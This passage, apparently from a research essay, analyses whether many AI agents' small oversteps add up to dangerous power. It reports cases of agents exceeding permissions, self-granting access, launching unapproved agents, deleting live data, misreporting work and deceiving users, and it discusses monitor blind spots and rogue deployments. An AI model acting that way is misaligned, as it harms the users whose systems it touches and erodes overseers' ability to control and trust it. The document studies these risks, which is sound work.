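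On average, the forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, respectively, when no prompt in the test had pushed the model above 50 percent, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers scored random sets of ten questions together. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead the model to choose a misaligned option were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

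These results show that a model's tendency to choose power varies with its assigned role in a partly predictable way. They are weaker evidence about whether such tendencies add up to dangerous behavior, because a model gains no power by choosing an option in a quiz. Jones and colleagues note that a model might behave differently when it can act freely, and they did not estimate aggregate risk for these questions.

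They state several limits of the method. Each forecast depends on only ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. They assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, but people may use a new model in new ways. Their largest simulated deployment was at most about a thousand times the size of the test, so they could still check the answers. Forecasts for billions of queries would have to extend the line much further without that check.

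### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

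They give two main reasons why forecasts can be too low. The highest scores may curve away from a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that appears in real use. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to an especially risky kind, a test of 100 prompts will usually contain none of them. The line then describes only ordinary prompts, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about 100 of the risky kind. Jones and colleagues may have had better results because their queries for each question all came from one set of instructions and were probably more alike than real prompts are. Forecasts for context-bound heuristics will likewise tend to be too low if agents overstep only in unusual situations that a small test leaves out.

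Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalize the model for the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on average and made the worst leaks much less likely. But an accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. When they removed a safeguard that lets training only lower risk scores, and kept the split between the two sets fixed, the forecast still improved, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have.

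For most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Using these estimates for 30 percent of their reworded questions, they accurately forecast the highest risks among the remaining 70 percent. This test was easier than it seems, because the random split put rewordings of nearly every question in both groups, so it didn't include new kinds of question. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside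 researchers don't have for most commercial models.

### Count and harm

A million trivial events may matter less than one severe event. Suppose that one run in ten leaves behind a file permission that costs a dollar to remove, and one run in ten million exposes a payment system at a cost of 50 million dollars. Ten million runs would produce, on average, one million trivial events and one severe event, and the severe event would account for 98 percent of the expected cost. A test of 1,000 runs would contain about 100 trivial events and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a severe one. If the developer trained away the trivial behavior, the trigger rate would fall about a millionfold, but the expected cost would fall by only 2 percent.

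Real events vary in severity, so the total depends on how quickly they become rarer as severity rises. The table compares three possibilities for 10,000 events, with severity in arbitrary units.

| How severity varies | Expected total | Size that about one event exceeds | Expected events above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution with an average of 1 | 10,000 | 9 | practically 0 |
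| Minimum of 1, and events ten times as severe are 100 times rarer | 20,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Minimum of 1, and events ten times as severe are about 13 times rarer | 110,000 | 4,300 | 5 |

Suppose an event above 1,000 is a catastrophe. With a hundred times as many runs, the exponential distribution would still produce practically no catastrophes, while the other two would produce about 1 and about 500.

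The aggregation claim depends on how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe. If they become rarer quickly, every event stays small, and the total can be dangerous only if small gains persist and combine. If they become rarer slowly, a single run could do much of the harm, and the danger would come more from one bad event than from accumulation.

Jones and colleagues' method does not settle this, because it records only whether a behavior occurred. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, connect rate to severity, but for wasted computing rather than power-seeking. They score each response by its length or repetitiveness and estimate the probability that a response's score reaches a high threshold. They keep the most severe responses in a sample, generate variations on the prompts that caused them, and repeat the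 process with a higher threshold each time. Multiplying the fractions that pass each threshold gives the estimated probability. If a tenth of the responses pass at each of three steps, the estimate is one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 responses, and it worked on ten open models as well as on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary interfaces.

The prompts in that study were artificial, assembled from another language model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. Applying the method to power-seeking would also require a score for how much power an action gains.

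## How often agents overstep in real use

Tests such as *SysAdmin* show how agents behave on tasks that researchers chose. Measuring how often agents overstep in ordinary work requires counting both the oversteps and the total runs, and usually only the company operating the agents has both counts. Outsiders mostly see the cases that somebody found alarming enough to publish.

### OpenAI's coding agents

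OpenAI has come closest to publishing a rate. In March 2026 it described a system for monitoring the coding agents that its own staff use. A language model reviews each agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning, and raises an alert if the behavior looks misaligned. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke misbehavior. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

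"Tens of millions" of runs could mean 20 million or 90 million, so 1,000 alerts is a rate between one in 20,000 runs and one in 90,000. The share of alerts that came from red-teaming, described only as "many," is also unclear. If it was between a tenth and nine tenths, ordinary work produced between 100 and 900 alerts, and its rate could be anywhere from one in 900,000 runs to one in 22,000. For the highest severity level, zero alerts in 20 million runs would rule out a rate above about one in 7 million, but only if the monitor would have recognized such a case.

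OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't. This is reassuring about misbehavior that a user would notice, but it is little evidence about misbehavior that neither the user nor the monitor would notice. The monitor was itself an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and may share some of the agents' blind spots.

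Some runs are also not monitored. In March, OpenAI put this share below 0.1 percent of its internal coding traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. In October, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behavior, tested OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives METR's estimate that, for GPT-5.5 and models of equal or greater ability, the system could check only about 75 to 94 percent of what agents did there. The two figures cover different models and months, so both could be right. If unmonitored runs resemble the rest, full coverage would raise the number of alerts by at most a third, which is small next to the other uncertainties. But agents in unusual setups are more likely to encounter situations unlike their training, so they may behave differently.

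Even the highest estimate from OpenAI's figures is about 300 times lower than the 1.4 percent that Azarm and colleagues measured in *SysAdmin*. Part of the gap comes from their choice of tasks where extra power might look useful. Their reviewers also counted small oversteps, such as starting a task that nobody had assigned, whereas OpenAI's figure covers only what the monitor rated as moderate or worse. An unneeded login key on a test server might never get that rating. OpenAI's figure is therefore a count of noticeable incidents, and the trigger rate for small gains, which matters for the aggregation claim, could be much higher.

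### Anthropic's search of past transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a rate depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic first found three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during such an evaluation. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

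Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations and training runs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. All four incidents happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, so neither rate describes ordinary use. The risk was concentrated in one faulty setup, and an average over hundreds of millions of unrelated transcripts gives almost no information about how a model would behave there. It is also debatable whether these were oversteps, since the models' instructions said that nothing outside the simulation was within reach.

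Anthropic's first search seemed complete but missed an incident, so a search that finds nothing may still have missed something. That caution applies to METR (2026), which said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

A search for severe incidents leaves out milder ones. In October, Anthropic published a further report on unauthorized actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations. *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to create and run examples of interacting with web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form with an invented tip and submitted it to the police. Anthropic says a filter treated the message as spam and it never reached the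 investigation. The instructions had banned several sensitive actions, but not submitting forms. The model plainly shouldn't have done this, but it gained no access, resources or influence from it.

### Incidents that users posted on X

The largest collection of incidents involving agents outside the AI companies comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned an AI system, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They collected 3,391,950 such posts from between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. An inexpensive language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including any text in screenshots, and scored it out of 9 for evidence of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or related behavior, such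 as openly ignoring an instruction. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5. Removing experiments and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

About 0.4 percent of the suspicious-looking posts (698 of 183,420) held up on closer reading. This is not a rate of misbehavior per run, because nobody knows how many runs the people posting on X had started, and the runs that went well left no trace in the data. The count of 698 is also incomplete, because it includes an incident only if somebody noticed it, took a screenshot, posted it publicly and described it in words that matched the search. An agent that quietly leaves a login key on a server would almost never be counted. If one incident in ten gets that far, there were about 7,000, and if one in 1,000 does, there were about 700,000.

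Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold, so growing public interest doesn't easily explain the rise. But the number of counted incidents depends on the number of runs, the trigger rate and the share of incidents that people report. If people ran agents five times as often by the end, the trigger rate could have stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that heavier use of agents may explain some of the increase, and that users may simply have begun posting better evidence.

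Some of the 698 incidents are probably not genuine. The researchers checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts, where it agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to measure a small error rate, which matters because almost all the posts are irrelevant. If Claude wrongly gave high scores to one in 1,000 irrelevant posts, about 180 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be mistakes. Screenshots can also be fake, and users can leave out what they told the agent to do. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received a 5, the lowest score that counted, which allows for partial evidence, minor behavior or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more.

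The damage was mostly limited and recoverable, with a few exceptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the servers and database behind a live service, including two and a half years of student submissions. A Google coding agent erased an entire drive of photographs and client work after its user asked it to clear a cache. The study found no catastrophic incident.

### METR's risk report and incident list

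Incident counts don't show why the agents overstepped. METR was better placed to judge that in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR mainly examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it robust enough to survive a serious effort to shut it down.

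As part of this work, METR began compiling *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of its 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own capability evaluations, participating companies shared two anonymously, and a language model found the other 24 in public documents. METR thinks most of the public cases happened in real use, and it left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke misbehavior.

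Of those 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which are safety reports on new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the 21 are from the card for Claude Mythos Preview. This distribution probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how often its models misbehave. The cases from METR's own evaluations aren't a random sample either, because METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and listed only the ones it found most interesting.

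METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection), with Claude Opus 4.7 doing part of the grading. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion partly reflects the method, since an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to be on the list.

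Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to its problem, then widened its margin of error so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". The agent deceived its user but gained no power, unless a better reputation counts as power.

METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions", some of them egregious, to complete the task or appear to have completed it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Greenblatt reached a similar view from his own daily use, and OpenAI said its monitoring had shown no sign of self-preservation or other motives beyond the assigned task.

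This is reasonable evidence against a unified drive in the models of early 2026. An agent with such a drive would sometimes seek power unrelated to its task, and METR looked where that was most likely to show. But companies could redact nonpublic information, and they could leave the project at any point without METR announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its conclusions. It can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

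The finding is less relevant to the aggregation claim, which predicts small gains during ordinary tasks rather than egregious grabs for long-term power. A list of the most striking incidents would leave out those small gains. An agent that takes extra access only to finish its job can still have that access afterward.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, expected the second round to begin within a few months of May. METR appears not to have published a second report by 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest tests of publicly available models. Those tests measure what models can do, not how often they overstep. METR's October work covered one company at a time, in the test of OpenAI's monitoring and in *Review of the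 "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

So the comparison across companies still describes February and March, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In September, CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reported that the full extent of such incidents might not yet be known. METR has since called on AI companies to track incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which still put METR's own list at 44 incidents. If companies published such records together with the number of runs, outsiders could calculate incident rates instead of guessing.

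### The share that concerns power

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe 26 separate incidents as examples and sort them by type of behavior, labeling six as power-seeking and two as self-replication. Counting both types as involving power gives a rough estimate of 31 percent of oversteps (eight of 26).

A stricter count would include only gains that would have lasted until somebody reversed them. By my reading of the descriptions, four incidents qualify:

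- A Gemini agent changed a project's settings to give itself permission to edit files that it was supposed only to read.
- An agent that had lost its access to the chat service Discord went on posting there from another agent's account.
- An agent signed up for an email service with its user's address and began obtaining an access key for itself.
- An agent with too much work launched a second agent without asking anyone.

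This gives 15 percent. A looser count would add three incidents to the original eight. In two, agents kept going after users told them to stop. In the third, the maintainer of a widely used software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him in an attempt to gain influence over his decisions. That makes 11 of 26, or 42 percent. Most of the remaining examples involve deleted data or false claims about finished work.

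These shares are probably too high, because the researchers chose examples to illustrate each type of behavior, and a rare type can take up as much of such a list as a common one. Combining them with OpenAI's figures still gives a rough rate of power-related incidents. This assumes that the share among OpenAI's alerts is similar and that the monitor caught everything of moderate severity.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
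|---|---|---|---|
| Runs monitored in five months | 90 million | 50 million | 20 million |
| Alerts from ordinary work | 100 | 500 | 900 |
| Share that concerns power | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Power-related alerts | 15 | 150 | 360 |
| Rate per run | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 56,000 |

The low and high rates differ by a factor of more than 100, mostly because OpenAI reported two of the quantities only as "tens of millions" and "many". Publishing exact numbers for both would remove that part of the uncertainty.

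In the middle case, OpenAI would see about one power-related alert a day, and in the high case two or three. People can review that many individually, and OpenAI did send its moderate alerts to its safety and security teams. If those alerts caught every improper gain at OpenAI, the company could easily keep up with correcting them. For the aggregation claim to hold, most of the gains would have to be too small to set off an alert or occur at organizations that monitor their agents less closely, and these counts include neither kind.

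## Whether uncoordinated actions cancel out

A count of agents' improper gains leaves out what they give up. Heuristics with no common aim should often work against each other. For example, one agent might keep a login key that it should have deleted, while another deletes a key that its team still needs. Unlike a unified drive, a heuristic also does nothing about a loss of access unless the loss happens to trigger it. If heuristics lead to gains and losses about equally, the two should mostly cancel out, and running more agents would increase activity without much changing who holds power.

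### The random walk

Suppose that every action affecting an agent's power either adds one unit or removes one. The running total is then a random walk. Let $\mu$ be the drift (the average change per action) and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, which measures how far a single action typically falls from that average. If the actions are independent, then after $N$ of them

$$\text{expected total}=N\mu,\qquad \text{scatter}=\sigma\sqrt{N}$$

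The scatter grows more slowly than the expected total because independent deviations partly offset each other. With no drift, the objection is correct. A million actions have a scatter of 1,000 units, or 0.1 percent of the number of actions, so the total usually ends up within one or two thousand units of zero. For a billion actions the scatter is about 32,000 units, or 0.003 percent.

Now suppose that 50.5 percent of actions gain a unit and 49.5 percent lose one. The average gain is 0.01 units per action, so a million actions have an expected total of 10,000, while the standard deviation is still about 1,000. A net loss would have to be ten standard deviations below the average, which practically never happens. Somebody watching a few agents would see nothing unusual, because after 100 actions the expected gain is 1 and the standard deviation is 10. The two are equal at 10,000 actions, and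 beyond that the average gain increasingly determines the result.

The number of runs needed to reach a million such actions depends on the trigger rate. At the 1.4 percent measured in *SysAdmin*, it would take about 70 million runs, which is within the range OpenAI monitored in five months. At one in 330,000, the middle estimate from OpenAI's own alerts, it would take 330 billion.

Gains and losses also differ in size. If an agent gains three units of power 40 percent of the time and loses one unit 60 percent of the time, most of its actions reduce its power, but it still gains an average of 0.6 units per action. Gains and losses can also affect different systems. When one agent gives up access to a test server and another takes access to a payroll system, the total may not change, but the payroll system is exposed.

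### Actions that are not independent

Copies of one model have the same heuristics, so they tend to respond alike to the same situation. If every pair of actions has a correlation of $\rho$, the scatter becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{N\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]}$$

The first term in the brackets comes from each action's own variance, and the second from the correlations between pairs. A million actions form nearly a trillion ordered pairs, so even a tiny correlation has a large effect. With $\rho=0.001$, the scatter rises from 1,000 to about 31,600. For large $N$, the scatter is close to $N\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. It then grows in proportion to the number of actions, so adding more actions no longer makes them cancel better. A million actions with this correlation cancel about as well as 1,000 independent ones.

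A correlation of 0.001 could arise from a condition that all the agents share, such as an outage at a widely used software service. If an action has a 51.6 percent chance of gaining power under that condition and a 48.4 percent chance under the opposite one, and the two conditions are equally likely, there is no drift on average. But a million actions under the same condition will almost always end near +31,600 or −31,600 rather than near zero.

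Correlation has no preferred direction, so a large loss of power is as likely as a large gain, and correlation doesn't show that agents will accumulate power. But because large totals remain possible, a lack of drift is less reassuring than it seems.

How much the actions cancel depends on how long the shared condition lasts. If the million actions are spread over 100 days, with each day's condition independent of the others, the daily effects partly cancel and the scatter is about 3,300. A habit stored in a model's parameters lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Before release, a developer who doesn't know the habit's direction faces something like the correlated case. After release, the habit has a fixed direction and acts as drift.

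Differences between companies' models should restore some independence. But Hägele and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger, so this protection may weaken.

### What could make the actions lean

If each run gave an agent a different goal, chosen at random, access, time and money would still help with most of those goals. Agents that reasoned about means would therefore tend to seek power in run after run, even if no goal outlasted its run. This is instrumental convergence applied to runs instead of agents, and it would make the combined effect of their actions lean toward power without any coordination.

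But a developer who can set an agent's goal for each run can also set limits. The developer could write standing instructions that forbid anything the operators would reject if they fully understood it, and rank that rule above the task. If agents reliably obeyed, it would matter much less that different goals share useful means. The strength of this source of drift therefore depends on how well agents keep to their limits when a limit gets in the way of the task.

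Training that rewards finished tasks can push in the same direction, as in the earlier password example. Careless mistakes may also tend to give an agent too much access, even if it has no preference for power. If an employer gives an agent exactly the access its task requires, the agent can't do the task with less, so any mistake about access that still lets it finish must leave it with more than it needs.

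Developers also train habits that work against power-seeking, such as deferring to users and asking before risky steps, and some agents stop early. Listing the habits on each side doesn't show which side is stronger, so that has to be measured.

The most direct evidence comes from Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They built 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, health care and software infrastructure. Each task gave an agent three low-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the job alone. The low-privilege tools failed at first with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

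Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of cases, with the small model Qwen3-8B highest at 64.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. The rates also depended on the kind of privilege. Qwen3.5-397B bypassed safety checks unnecessarily in 45.7 percent of the relevant cases, but widened the scope of its actions in only 13.1 percent. For GPT-5.2, the most common kind was privilege that persists over time, at 16.5 percent.

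Whether this counts as a lean toward power depends on the comparison. An agent that chose a tool at random on every turn would have overreached in at least 83 percent of cases, assuming that each low-privilege tool failed once and then worked. Every model overreached less often than that, so all eleven had some tendency to prefer lower privileges. But every departure from what the tasks required was toward more privilege, because an agent could not use too little and still succeed. An agent that gave up would not have counted as overreaching, but it would not have lowered the other agents' scores either.

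The effect of failures is more informative because failures are a shared trigger that shifts behavior in one direction. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool 5 times at the start, 13 times after trying one low-privilege tool, and 35 times after trying two. Only cases still in progress could reach each later stage, so the rate rose from 0.9 percent to at least 2.4 percent and then to at least 6.7 percent. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in models from several other companies. An outage that broke many agents' tools at once would tend to raise their privileges together, with both correlation and drift.

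Agents may use stronger tools prematurely partly because they don't know how much privilege each tool carries. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that giving agents this information reduced premature use of stronger tools in every model that had a measurable rate of it. Adding irrelevant details in the same format did not help, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement. Agents that change their choice when they know the privilege level probably weren't choosing the tool for its privilege.

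Neither study measures drift in the full sense. The agents were allowed to use all six tools, so their choices went beyond what the task required but weren't forbidden. The tools were also simulated, and the agents kept nothing afterward.

### The hot mess theory

The objection that incoherent agents are less dangerous appeared earlier in the debate about superintelligence. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed the "hot mess theory", which suggests that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He doubted the common assumption in arguments about AI takeover that a very intelligent system will also pursue one goal very consistently. People are intelligent and still undermine their own plans, and language models that misbehave rarely seem to be following a clear goal of their own.

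Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea that more intelligent entities behave less coherently with a survey, which Hägele and colleagues also describe. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five other people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains an entity's behavior. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

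The survey measured the opinions of 14 of his acquaintances, who had similar backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question differently. People may also find it harder to recognize the goals of more intelligent organisms, which would make those organisms look less coherent than they are.

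*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* grants that advanced AI may be far from perfectly coherent, but denies that this makes it safe. The raters considered the US Congress one of the least coherent organizations, yet if it were given the power to achieve nearly anything, it would probably still protect that power and use it. On this view, instrumental convergence requires only some coherence. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total ability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the system becomes five times as effective despite being less coherent.

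According to the same reply, Sohl-Dickstein, in a later discussion on Twitter, called losing control of a collection of hot messes a worryingly plausible scenario. That is close to the aggregation claim, and he did more than anyone else to popularize incoherence as a reason to worry less about a single AI with the wrong goal.

### Measuring inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later joined Alexander Hägele and others to replace the survey with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

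$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has mostly variance. The researchers call the share due to variance the error-incoherence:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

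The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, and had the frontier models fix real software problems. They also asked questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in nearly every sample. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

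Their most consistent result was that variance made up a larger share of models' errors when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same. A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

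Model size had a less clear effect. Among the Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing network size reduced bias faster than variance, so the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

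Another experiment averaged the answers that o4-mini gave to the same question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is rarely possible for agents, because they usually can't undo an action in the world and try it again.

Because of these results, Hägele and colleagues think failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They still regard goals that developers train into an AI by mistake as a serious problem, and think research on badly chosen rewards becomes more important if their findings hold.

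### Critics and replies

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticizes the word "incoherence", which the researchers originally used without qualification. It argues that readers will take the word to mean a muddled agent, whereas the measure only describes how errors divide between bias and variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as extremely incoherent, although it almost never makes a mistake. A rock that always gives the same response would score as extremely coherent. Neither score shows whether the system could pursue a goal against people's wishes.

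The post also disputes the claims about model size. It argues that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a tendency to pursue the wrong thing.

It also objects to Hägele and colleagues' theoretical argument that systems that optimize a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems, so developers would need considerable effort to produce one. Systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small part of all possible systems, yet training regularly produces them. Developers are also making that effort, because they want agents that can work reliably for long periods.

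In a reply under the post, one of the paper's authors agreed with part of this, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The researchers then changed the main term to "error-incoherence". They also added a warning to their online summary that their method needs tasks with a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals.

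In a longer reply, a co-author defended the main idea, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce errors overall but don't try to control how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance, so the division is worth measuring. The co-author added that an AI that deceived people in pursuit of its own goal would consistently produce an outcome they didn't want, so it would count as biased. That is true if the test brings out the deception, but if the AI behaves well whenever it is tested, measuring its bias and variance won't reveal the deception.

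According to another published critique, longer attempts do give less consistent answers, but the experiment doesn't show why. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long one could make a case for several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering.

A third critique argues that the measure combines different failures. An agent may forget an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and choose badly anyway. The critique predicts that forgetting explains most of the inconsistency in long runs. It suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision to see if the error disappears, but reports no such experiment.

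When an agent drifts from its instructions, forgetting what it was supposed to build may lead it to fail in any direction, but forgetting a rule such as "don't use the administrator account" can only make it less restricted. Forgetting limits would therefore shift its behavior toward power even if it forgot instructions at random.

### Why inconsistent errors can still add up

Error-incoherence and drift measure different things. We can compare them by applying the error-incoherence formula to an agent's change in power, with no change as the correct result. The bias is then the drift. The table shows four hypothetical agents.

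| What one action does | Share of error due to variance | Expected total after one million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always gains one unit | 0% | 1,000,000 |
| Gains one unit in 1 of 1,000 cases, otherwise nothing | 99.9% | 1,000, with a scatter of 32 |
| Gains one unit 50.5% of the time, loses one 49.5% | 99.99% | 10,000, with a scatter of 1,000 |
| Gains and loses one unit equally often | 100% | 0, with a scatter of 1,000 |

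On the test, the last three agents would all look almost entirely incoherent, but two of them accumulate power. For the agent with the 50.5 percent chance of gaining, variance accounts for 99.99 percent of the error in one action. After a million independent actions, the square of the expected total is 100 million and the variance is 1 million, so drift accounts for 99 percent of the error and the agent reliably gains power. The same arithmetic applies to the averaging experiment with o4-mini, where combining many answers removed variance and left bias in place.

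The measure also depends on how rare an error is. Under the squared-error formula that Hägele and colleagues use for software tests, a model that fails a test in a fraction $q$ of its attempts has a squared bias of $q^2$ and a variance of $q(1-q)$. The share of the error due to variance is $1-q$, so rarer failures score as more incoherent. An agent that wrongly kept its access in one run out of 10,000 would score as 99.99 percent incoherent, even if no agent ever made the opposite mistake of wrongly giving up access.

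The aggregation claim depends on actions leaning consistently in one direction, which Hägele and colleagues' framework treats as bias. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, but worry that it would dominate where developers train on badly specified objectives, such as one that rewards an agent for finishing tasks without penalizing unnecessary access. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the most likely source of a consistent lean.

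The results are better evidence against a unified drive than against the aggregation claim. If a model's answers about being disconnected change from one sample to the next, it probably doesn't hold a fixed position on its own survival, at least in that kind of test. The aggregation claim doesn't require a fixed position. It depends on how many instances would act to protect themselves and whether other instances would do anything to offset those actions. Instances that simply accept being shut down don't offset them, because they do nothing to stop the instances that refuse.

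A direct test would record each agent's permissions, credentials, spending and running jobs before and after ordinary tasks, including anything it gave up. A large imbalance between gains and losses of power would be easy to detect. If agents gained power in 60 percent of the relevant actions and lost it in 40 percent, about 100 independent actions would usually put the average change two standard deviations above zero. A split of 50.5 to 49.5 would take about 40,000 actions, and the 2,800 tasks in *SysAdmin* produced only 40 confirmed oversteps.

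## How gains accumulate when nothing takes them back

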